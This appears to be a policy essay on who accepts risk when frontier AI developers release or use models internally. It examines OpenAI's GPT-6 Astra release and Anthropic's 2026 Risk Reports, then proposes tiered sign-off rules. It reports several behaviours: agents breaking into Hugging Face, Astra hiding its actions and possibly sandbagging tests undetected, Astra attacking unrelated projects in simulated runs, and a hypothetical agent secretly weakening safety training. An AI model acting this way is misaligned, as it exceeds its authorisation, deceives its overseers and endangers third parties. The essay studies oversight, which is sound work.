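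| Microsoft | Capability levels | Security measures depend on the level | None: Executive Officers or their delegates decide |
| Amazon | Critical capability thresholds | Measures against misuse not matched to levels | None named, but results above a threshold go to three senior officials |
| Meta | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome | Measures against misuse not matched to levels | None named |
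| xAI | Specific thresholds removed from the final version | Measures against misuse not matched to levels | None named |

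## What do developers' published decisions show about who accepted the risk?

OpenAI says its "leadership" decided to release its first model rated Critical for cyberattacks, but it hasn't published a name. Nineteen days later it used the same words about two models with a lower rating. Anthropic raised some of its risk ratings in August 2026, but its policy doesn't require someone more senior to make the decision when a rating is higher.

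### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, was not involved. The company still paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened security.

Astra's own test results then caused a further delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

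By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it, in OpenAI's published account |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Some training stops for two weeks | "We" |
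| 6 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | "Us" |
| 28 August | A large training run restarts | "We" |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough | "We" |
| 3 September | Release of Astra | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and "OpenAI leadership" determines |
| 22 September | Release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High | The same two |
| 29 September | Release of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra | The same two |

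OpenAI seems to have rated Astra cautiously. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a well-protected browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges from Irregular, an outside security lab, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI does not explain how it weighed the two results.

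OpenAI's leadership signs at both levels, so nobody at the company could have avoided a senior signature by rating Astra only High. The lower rating could still have been tempting because it would have let them avoid some expensive safeguards.

### What risk remained?

OpenAI published Astra's safeguards in some detail. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, checks conversations for misuse, watches for actions that the user didn't authorise, and can suspend accounts. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work. That limit is the closest the published record comes to a condition on accepting the risk.

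The company was also fairly open about what could still go wrong:

- Some tricks that make the model ignore its rules probably still exist.
- The monitoring may miss a harmful action or step in too late.
- When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, the model was much better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra secretly tried to do badly in a test, OpenAI would probably not catch it reliably.

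OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary most people would read, lists the loss of monitorability as one of seven main points. This loss also affects the assessment, because OpenAI relies on tests to conclude that Astra is below its High threshold for AI that improves itself.

OpenAI describes how bad the harm could be. Its scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with consequences in the billions of dollars. It does not estimate how likely any of these is with the safeguards in place, so a reader can't work out a risk level or compare the risk with a limit.

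Some of the figures could be used in such an estimate. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI warns that the simulation reflects internal use better than customer use, and puts more emphasis on the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 73 flags.

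The card also relies on that kind of comparison to justify releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI is "confident in still deploying this model" because Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did. This comparison is evidence that Astra behaves better, but not necessarily that it is less dangerous, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 34 of Irregular's challenges. Someone had to judge whether Astra's better behaviour made up for its greater ability, and the card does not set out that judgement.

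OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well aligned. This would be a useful acceptance criterion if the company published the limit. OpenAI plans to share more about its approach.

### One sentence about the decision

According to the system card, an internal report informed the "Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". This wording makes clear that the group advised and the leadership decided, as the company's rules require.

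The card does not make clear who accepted the risk for Astra, or when. The CEO can delegate the decision, so the signatory could have been the CEO or a vice-president. The card gives the release date but not the decision date. OpenAI already believed on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough, so the leadership may have decided by then, or may have waited for the last test results.

The leadership also determined that the safeguards were "sufficient", which is not quite the same as accepting the remaining risk, because it suggests that Astra passed a test. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Applying it to Astra takes so much judgement that finding the safeguards sufficient probably amounts to accepting the remaining risk. But an executive who signs a statement that safeguards are sufficient may feel less responsible for any remaining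 harm than one who signs a statement accepting the risk of it.

The card should also have shown whether someone more senior decided when the risk was more serious. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Sol and Luna only High, but it credited the same group and the same "leadership" with all three releases. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, the CEO personally decided on Astra and delegated the other two decisions.

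The card does not mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review any release, so it may have reviewed Astra without OpenAI saying so. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Fouad Matin, a researcher there, explained the launch plans to reporters on 1 September (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes both). Neither the briefing nor the card identifies them as the people who accepted the risk.

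OpenAI did better with dots, which are agents that run on Astra. It tested them separately, and its leadership made a new determination instead of relying on the earlier decision. Testers had found weaknesses that let them manipulate the agents, and OpenAI had not fully fixed these. The company wrote that "deployment is appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them", and explained that most attacks took a lot of preparation and were often hard to repeat. This passage states a known weakness, a decision and a reason, which is most of what a short acceptance record needs, but it lacks the name of the person who accepted the risk and an end date for the acceptance.

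### Risks taken before the release

The leadership's determination covered Astra's public launch. But a model that takes unauthorised actions can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened when agents attacked Hugging Face. The US military would require someone to accept that risk before the first test.

OpenAI recognises that a model can be dangerous before its release. After the July break-in, it required models to pass tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted use. It paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements and held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, once the requirements were in place.

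Restarting that run meant taking a risk that OpenAI had considered serious enough to stop it. The company has published the conditions for restarting, but it attributes the decision to restart only to "we". It also attributes the decision to let staff use Astra as a coding agent only to "we".

### Objections in the published record

The system card contains no objection from inside OpenAI, but it includes reservations from outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. It found little misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, doing so in about half of the samples at the highest setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

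The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more cause for concern when it put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would attack the wrong target, the model made no attempts.

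Publishing both results was fair to readers. A fuller record would also have included an answer, as R. Bell's did for the parcel company's coding agent. If the leadership thought 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs were tolerable because of the other safeguards, or because the model may have known the targets were fake, they could have said so in one sentence.

On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and warned that the absence of failures in them does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. It listed the change at the top of the card, which is good practice, but readers still can't tell whether the leadership had seen that warning when it decided to release Astra.

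### Anthropic's ratings in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report assesses misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

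Two ratings rose, but neither went above "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains:

- The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low".
- The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards.
- The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it, because its models had outgrown the best tests.

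Anthropic built the misalignment rating on a more formal model than the other ratings, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Outsiders can check a formal model step by step more easily than a rating based on general judgement.

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The company had not noticed the gap when it published its first Risk Report in February.

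Whoever accepted the risk in February therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. The Osprey's engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that pilots would land at the first warning. Anthropic found its mistake and retroactively changed the old rating to a worse one, so later readers can see that the first decision was based on a factual error. Few acceptance schemes in other industries clearly require such a correction.

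Anthropic's policy makes it easier to work out who decided. If risk rises from "very low" to "low", the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, unless the case relies heavily on marginal risk. A company that rates its own risks as low has little need to argue from marginal risk, so the two executives' approval was probably enough.

The August report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web. The model is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A scheme that required risk acceptance only at release would therefore have missed one of the company's most capable models. Outsiders get an account of the decision to use such a model internally when a later report covers it, possibly months after staff began using the model.

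### An outside check on the estimate

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. By August the rating was "low". ai.rud.is describes that rating as unchanged, so Anthropic may already have raised it after the review.

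This is close to what US bank regulators meant by effective challenge, because the reviewers' criticism seems to have led to changes. METR also saw more than the public did. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

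METR checked Anthropic's risk estimate but not its decision to accept the risk. It could tell Anthropic that "very low" was too optimistic, but it could not stop the company from going ahead. Its role is much like that of a bank's validators, except that it works outside the company and publishes its findings.

METR's review of the August report also came too late to inform the people who had decided in August. METR published it on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report came out, when it could still correct the record and influence the next decision. A bank's approval committee, by contrast, would normally see the validators' findings before it votes.

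### A threshold and a pause

In August, AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

A finding of this kind covers more than a single model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2. A company's research speed depends on all the AI its staff use, including internal models like Model 2, so the company could exceed a limit on research speed even if no single released model did. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, probably had a large part in the finding. The officer also shares the later decision on whether to accept the risk of continuing the research.

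On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown in an essay. News reports described it in three ways:

- Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases of new advanced models.
- Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to one model.
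- Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had moved the first stage of the next model's training from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

The differences matter for identifying which risk Anthropic declined to take, because a company can stop releasing models and keep training them, or the reverse.

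The announcement shows that the CEO speaks for the company on such a decision, but it is weaker evidence of who made the decision. Amodei published the essay on a personal website and wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". "We" could mean the two executives who sign Risk Reports, the board, or the company in general. If Anthropic resumes in January, the record of that decision should identify who judged the progress satisfactory.

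### What the public record leaves out

The companies may have better internal records of these decisions. OpenAI describes part of its system card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review. There may also be minutes that name each signatory, letters that delegate authority, and written objections with answers. An auditor with access could find that OpenAI's CEO signed for Astra after a long argument, or that a delegate signed without any argument, since the published documents are consistent with both.

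Anthropic also chooses what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to welcome them because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. thezvi welcomes them only on the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

Both companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers, as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards would. But an attacker gains nothing from learning that the CEO accepted a risk on 2 September, or that two of nine advisers disagreed. A company may have other reasons to withhold a signatory's name, such as fear of harassment or lawsuits, but these don't apply to the signatory's position, so OpenAI could omit the name and still publish whether the CEO or a delegate decided.

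## Would authority tiers suit frontier AI?

Authority tiers could work at an AI developer, but copying the military matrix would probably work badly, because nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to use it to decide who signs. It would be better to send decisions to more senior people when the possible harm is severe, the evidence is weak or the harm would be hard to stop. The largest risks should also need the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the release, though people well suited to that job are hard to find.

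### What if nobody knows the probability?

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new model will help to cause a catastrophe within a year. Their estimates are 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. On the scale in the appendix to MIL-STD-882E, the average (about 1 in 300) makes the risk High, the median (1 in 10,000) makes it Serious and the lowest estimate makes it Medium. The same three estimates could therefore justify giving the decision to any of three signatories, and the project's own staff would probably choose which figure to use. The fighter's oxygen valve had a similar problem, but more testing would at least have narrowed the range.

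For AI, more testing may not help much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of loss of control lack relevant historical data, and that one AI risk may consist of many interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. It also warns that a numerical score can hide this uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

US aviation can use a numerical limit, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible, and often omit outside factors such as the attackers a model might help.

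The best reply to this objection is to choose the signatory by severity, uncertainty and reversibility. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that when a risk is very uncertain, HSE often gives more weight to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are, as with the release of genetically modified organisms. HSE asks for stricter safeguards as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It applies this reasoning to safeguards, but the same reasoning would justify a more senior signatory.

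The US government has used a scheme of this kind for spacecraft. The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), a presidential memorandum, set three tiers for government launches that carry radioactive material:

- **Tier I** covered smaller quantities. The head of the agency sponsoring the mission could authorise the launch.
- **Tier II** covered larger quantities, and reactors that run on low-enriched uranium. The same official decided, but first had to consider a review by a board drawn from several agencies.
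- **Tier III** covered reactors with any other fuel. It also covered any launch with at least a 1 in a million chance of an accident that would expose a member of the public to more than 25 rem, a large dose of radiation. These launches needed the President's authorisation, although the director of the White House science office could give it for missions outside defence and intelligence.

The quantity and type of nuclear material set a launch's minimum tier, and the estimated accident risk could only raise it. A team launching a reactor fueled with highly enriched uranium could not get a more junior signatory by arguing that an accident was unlikely. The White House justified the fuel rule by citing nuclear proliferation, not accidents, but an AI developer could adopt a similar rule. For example, releasing a model's weights could always require the top tier. Estimates still mattered in the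 nuclear scheme, because a large plutonium source with an estimated risk of 0.9 in a million would have stayed in Tier II rather than moving up.

The memorandum also kept the acceptance criterion separate from the tiers. Its guideline for exposures above 25 rem was a probability of no more than 1 in 100,000. A launch with a probability of 1 in 500,000 would have met the guideline and still needed the President's approval.

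Relying on severity causes a different problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They answer with a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner proceed when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no safeguard is too expensive if the harm is infinitely bad, so under this principle nobody could ever release anything unless the severity is finite. The developer therefore has to set a limit on how bad it considers the harm, and few executives would want to sign their name to that number.

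Being able to switch off a model can also give a misleading impression of reversibility. A developer can do this within minutes on its own servers, but it won't remove a virus design that somebody copied the day before. The signatory needs to know whether the company could stop the resulting harm, which is often much harder.

### Would every decision go to the chief executive?

If severity counts for more than probability, almost any risk involving a frontier model might look catastrophic. The chief executive would then have to sign for almost all these risks, and the tiers would do little to divide decisions among different levels of management.

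This would be a serious objection if developers only made decisions about major releases, but most of their decisions are smaller. Suppose a developer makes these decisions in a year:

- 4 major releases
- 30 minor model updates
- 50 changes to safeguards
- 40 new tools for its models to use
- 200 requests to relax a safeguard for a trusted customer

If all four releases and a tenth of the other decisions go to the chief executive, the chief executive will have 36 decisions a year, or three a month, and could read the papers for each.

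In the nuclear scheme, too, the tiers saved senior people's time. Ambrose (2019), a science policy writer at the American Institute of Physics, described the scheme as delegating decisions about less risky missions. It also avoided repeated work by letting engineers write one safety report for a type of nuclear system, setting out the conditions in which they had shown it to be safe. Later missions within those conditions did not have to repeat the analysis. The agencies were supposed to review the report every year. An AI developer could set similar limits for a family of models and let junior staff approve changes within them.

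Authority tiers might help most with internal use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and some researchers suspect that companies have hardly any governance for those decisions. A public release has a date and a system card, and somebody has to approve it, but internal use can spread from team to team without anyone deciding that the whole company should have the model.

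Authority tiers don't help when nobody notices that there is a decision to make. Anthropic did not know about the gap in its biological weapons filters, so no rule about seniority would have led anyone to escalate it.

A scheme based on severity also needs a way to screen out far-fetched scenarios, because someone can always imagine a chain of events in which a new spreadsheet tool leads to a pandemic. HSE takes special precautions only if there is good reason, based on evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur. The RPC, the committee that scrutinises the British government's regulatory proposals, likewise expects robust evidence of how severe and irreversible the harm would be, and wants departments to consider the effect on innovation. The spreadsheet scenario would fail these tests, but loss of control would pass HSE's because OpenAI's agents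 have already broken into another company's systems.

### Who signs for the public?

The most senior person at an AI company usually has the most to gain from a launch. If the model helps someone start a pandemic, most of the victims will be people who had no part in the decision. The US military requires the users' command to agree before anyone accepts its larger risks, but nobody at an AI company has that role for the public.

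The public had no such representative in later US space programmes either. NASA's Cassini spacecraft, launched in 1997, carried 33 kilograms of plutonium, and Ambrose recalls that opponents sued to stop the launch and lost. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for a right to concur, since a court will mostly consider whether the agency followed the law.

Feakins and colleagues suggest a partial answer by separating two decisions. Regulators, users, developers and others concerned decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the risk of a particular system or spend more on reducing it. The public could therefore influence the acceptance criterion without signing each acceptance.

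Some other industries leave certain decisions about acceptable risk to people outside the company. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note. HSE went further with nuclear power, considering what safeguards the power stations should have but leaving Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. At AI companies, the developer usually both writes the criterion and decides whether its own model meets it. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let the public contribute to the criteria, for example through panels that bring together different interests.

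A say in the criterion may not be enough, as an example from Feakins and colleagues shows. A developer trains its model on human feedback so that it stops giving out information about weapons. The training may also make the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear, and the risk owner can accept this. Users get the bad advice but have no say in that choice unless someone has already written a criterion for sycophancy.

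A second signatory with the power to refuse could represent people outside the company. There are at least four candidates.

A board can dismiss the chief executive and demand the company's papers, so it has real power to refuse a launch. But the directors' duties are mainly to the company, which loses money if a launch is late. They also get most of their information from the executives whose decision they are checking. Board approval is still worth having because it makes more people answerable for the decision, but it adds little independence.

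A company can appoint a trust whose trustees gain nothing from a launch. Anthropic's trust already has this role in marginal-risk cases. But the public does not choose the trustees, the company decides what the trust may do, and trustees without their own technical staff depend on the company's account of the risk.

Outside reviewers are the best people to test the risk estimate, as validators do at a bank. But Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external reviewer, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they scored committed the developer to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Possible remedies include a shared fund to pay reviewers, rotating reviewers from a regulator's list, and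 a legal right to publish critical findings. Even a fully independent reviewer has no special right to decide what risks the public should bear.

A regulator is the only one of the four with a public mandate. Under the nuclear launch memorandum, the Secretary of Transportation licensed commercial launches in all three tiers, so a private company could not authorise its own. An AI regulator would struggle to do this job well at first, because only a few well-resourced organisations can evaluate frontier models rigorously. It would also act for one country, while the harm might spread to many.

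A government can have a conflict of interest too. When the US government launched its own nuclear spacecraft, the President was the final signatory and also oversaw the agency that wanted the launch. That agency could restrict, on national security grounds, who took part in the review. A government that wanted a powerful model for its armed forces might be as eager as the company to release it.

Using two of these bodies is probably best for the largest risks. Outside reviewers would check the evidence, and then a regulator, or a trust until a capable regulator exists, would decide whether to concur. The reviewers would have to start early. The nuclear review board began work after the mission's conceptual design and pointed out gaps in the analysis while there was still time to fill them. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came too late to do the same.

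### An illustrative set of tiers

The following scheme and its thresholds are only illustrative. Staff find the tier by assuming that the most important safeguard has failed and describing the worst harm they have good reason to think could follow.

| Tier | Worst credible harm | Who accepts the risk | Who must concur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No serious injuries, and losses under $1 million | Product manager | Nobody |
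| 2 | Serious injuries, up to 50 deaths, or losses of $1 million to $1 billion | An executive who does not run the product | Head of safety testing |
| 3 | More than 50 deaths, or losses over $1 billion | Chief executive | The board's safety committee |
| 4 | As in tier 3, but with weak evidence or a harm the company could not stop | Chief executive | The safety committee, and an outside body that can refuse |

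Five rules go with the table:

- A decision moves up one tier if the evidence is weak, if the company could not stop the harm once it had begun, or both.
- Evidence counts as weak until someone outside the project has checked it. For a catastrophic harm, that person must also come from outside the company.
- A high estimate of probability can move a decision up, but a low one cannot move it down.
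- A change that stays within the limits of an earlier acceptance goes to tier 1, however bad the possible harm.
- Every acceptance has an end date. The UK Government has a similar principle for irreversible risks that it cannot assess with confidence, and plans to revisit its decisions as knowledge changes.

Developers have a reason to build more than one safeguard if the tier is set by assuming that the main one fails. With only one filter between a user and a dangerous answer, the worst credible harm is whatever that answer could cause. A second, independent safeguard might reduce that harm and move the decision to a lower tier.

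### Three decisions

Suppose a developer applies this scheme to three invented cases: a minor model update, wide internal use of an autonomous agent, and the release of a model that has crossed a capability threshold for hacking.

| Decision | Worst credible harm | Evidence | Could the company stop the harm? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update that fixes errors in spreadsheets | Catastrophic, as for the current model | Within limits already accepted | Not relevant within those limits | 1 |
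| Agent for 3,000 staff, with access to training code | Catastrophic: it secretly weakens the safety training of the next model | Weak: simulated tests only | Perhaps not | 4 |
| Public release of the hacking model on the company's servers | Catastrophic: a self-spreading attack on power networks | Good: outside reviewers spent six weeks on it | No | 4 |

The current model completes 44 of 100 test break-ins, and the chief executive's acceptance covers later versions that complete up to 47. After a minor update the model completes 45, so a product manager can sign the same day. This seems right, since otherwise the chief executive would have to review even minor changes, such as those to spreadsheet features.

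The limit has to be measured from the version the chief executive accepted. If staff compared each update only with the one before and allowed three more break-ins each time, ten updates could take the model from 44 break-ins to 74 without anyone senior signing. Ziosi and colleagues report a similar concern about marginal risk, that the total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps shifting.

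The scheme works less well if the update changes something the tests don't measure. The spreadsheet training might also make the model more sycophantic, which the hacking score would not show. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards are tested on short exchanges, while some harms build up over months. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given harmful advice across many separate chats. A product manager could approve an update that made such harm more likely without anyone more senior hearing of it. The developer could add tests of long conversations to the limits, but only after someone had thought of the problem.

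An internal agent that can edit training code could affect every later model, and switching it off would not necessarily undo changes that nobody had found. An outside body should probably have a say in accepting that risk, even though Tier 4 looks severe for a tool that no customer will use.

The drawback is that staff will want to avoid the top tier. They could start with a 50-person trial in which the agent has no access to training code. The worst credible harm might then be an attack that costs another company $20 million, which belongs in tier 2. Because the evidence is weak, the trial moves up to tier 3, where the chief executive and the board's safety committee would have to approve it, and that is too senior for a test of this size. The decision would drop to tier 2 if the security team first checked the evidence and found that it could shut the agent down before an attack did much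 damage. The check would be worth the week it took, and the trial would provide better evidence for the larger decision.

But 20 trials of 50 people each would give the agent to 1,000 staff without a tier 4 decision, so somebody has to look at the total, as with the Osprey.

The tier for the public release depends on which attack the staff describe. If criminals need the model at every step, the company can stop the attack by closing their accounts, and with well-checked evidence this would be a tier 3 decision. If the model writes a program that spreads by itself, closing the accounts would not stop it. The rules require using the worst credible scenario, so the decision belongs in tier 4. But a team that wanted to avoid the outside body would have a reason to call the second scenario far-fetched, much as a military programme might prefer an estimate just under one in a million.

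Few catastrophic harms would stop when the company switched off the model, so nearly all major releases might go to tier 4. The scheme would still separate major releases from smaller decisions, but it would do little to distinguish major releases from each other. A release with one catastrophic risk would also go to the same people as a release with five. The tiers do not solve the problem of combining different AI risks into one judgement, which Ziosi and colleagues list as unsolved.

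The scheme works worst in an emergency. Suppose attackers find a way past the hacking model's main filter on a Sunday morning. Engineers write a patch by noon, but nobody outside the project has checked it. The patch changes a safeguard against a catastrophic harm, so it is a tier 4 decision, and the filter stays broken while the developer tries to reach the outside body. The developer needs an exception that lets engineers on duty restrict or switch off a model without a signature. A patch is harder to exempt because it might close one gap and open another. The engineers could block the affected feature at once and have someone check the patch before they turn the feature back on.

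The scheme also requires a signature to release a model but not to delay it. The hacking model might help hospitals find flaws in their systems before criminals do. If the chief executive delays its release for three months, some hospitals may suffer attacks they could have prevented, and no one will have signed for that risk. The developer could also require a short record for a refusal or a long delay, stating the expected harm from releasing the model and from withholding it.
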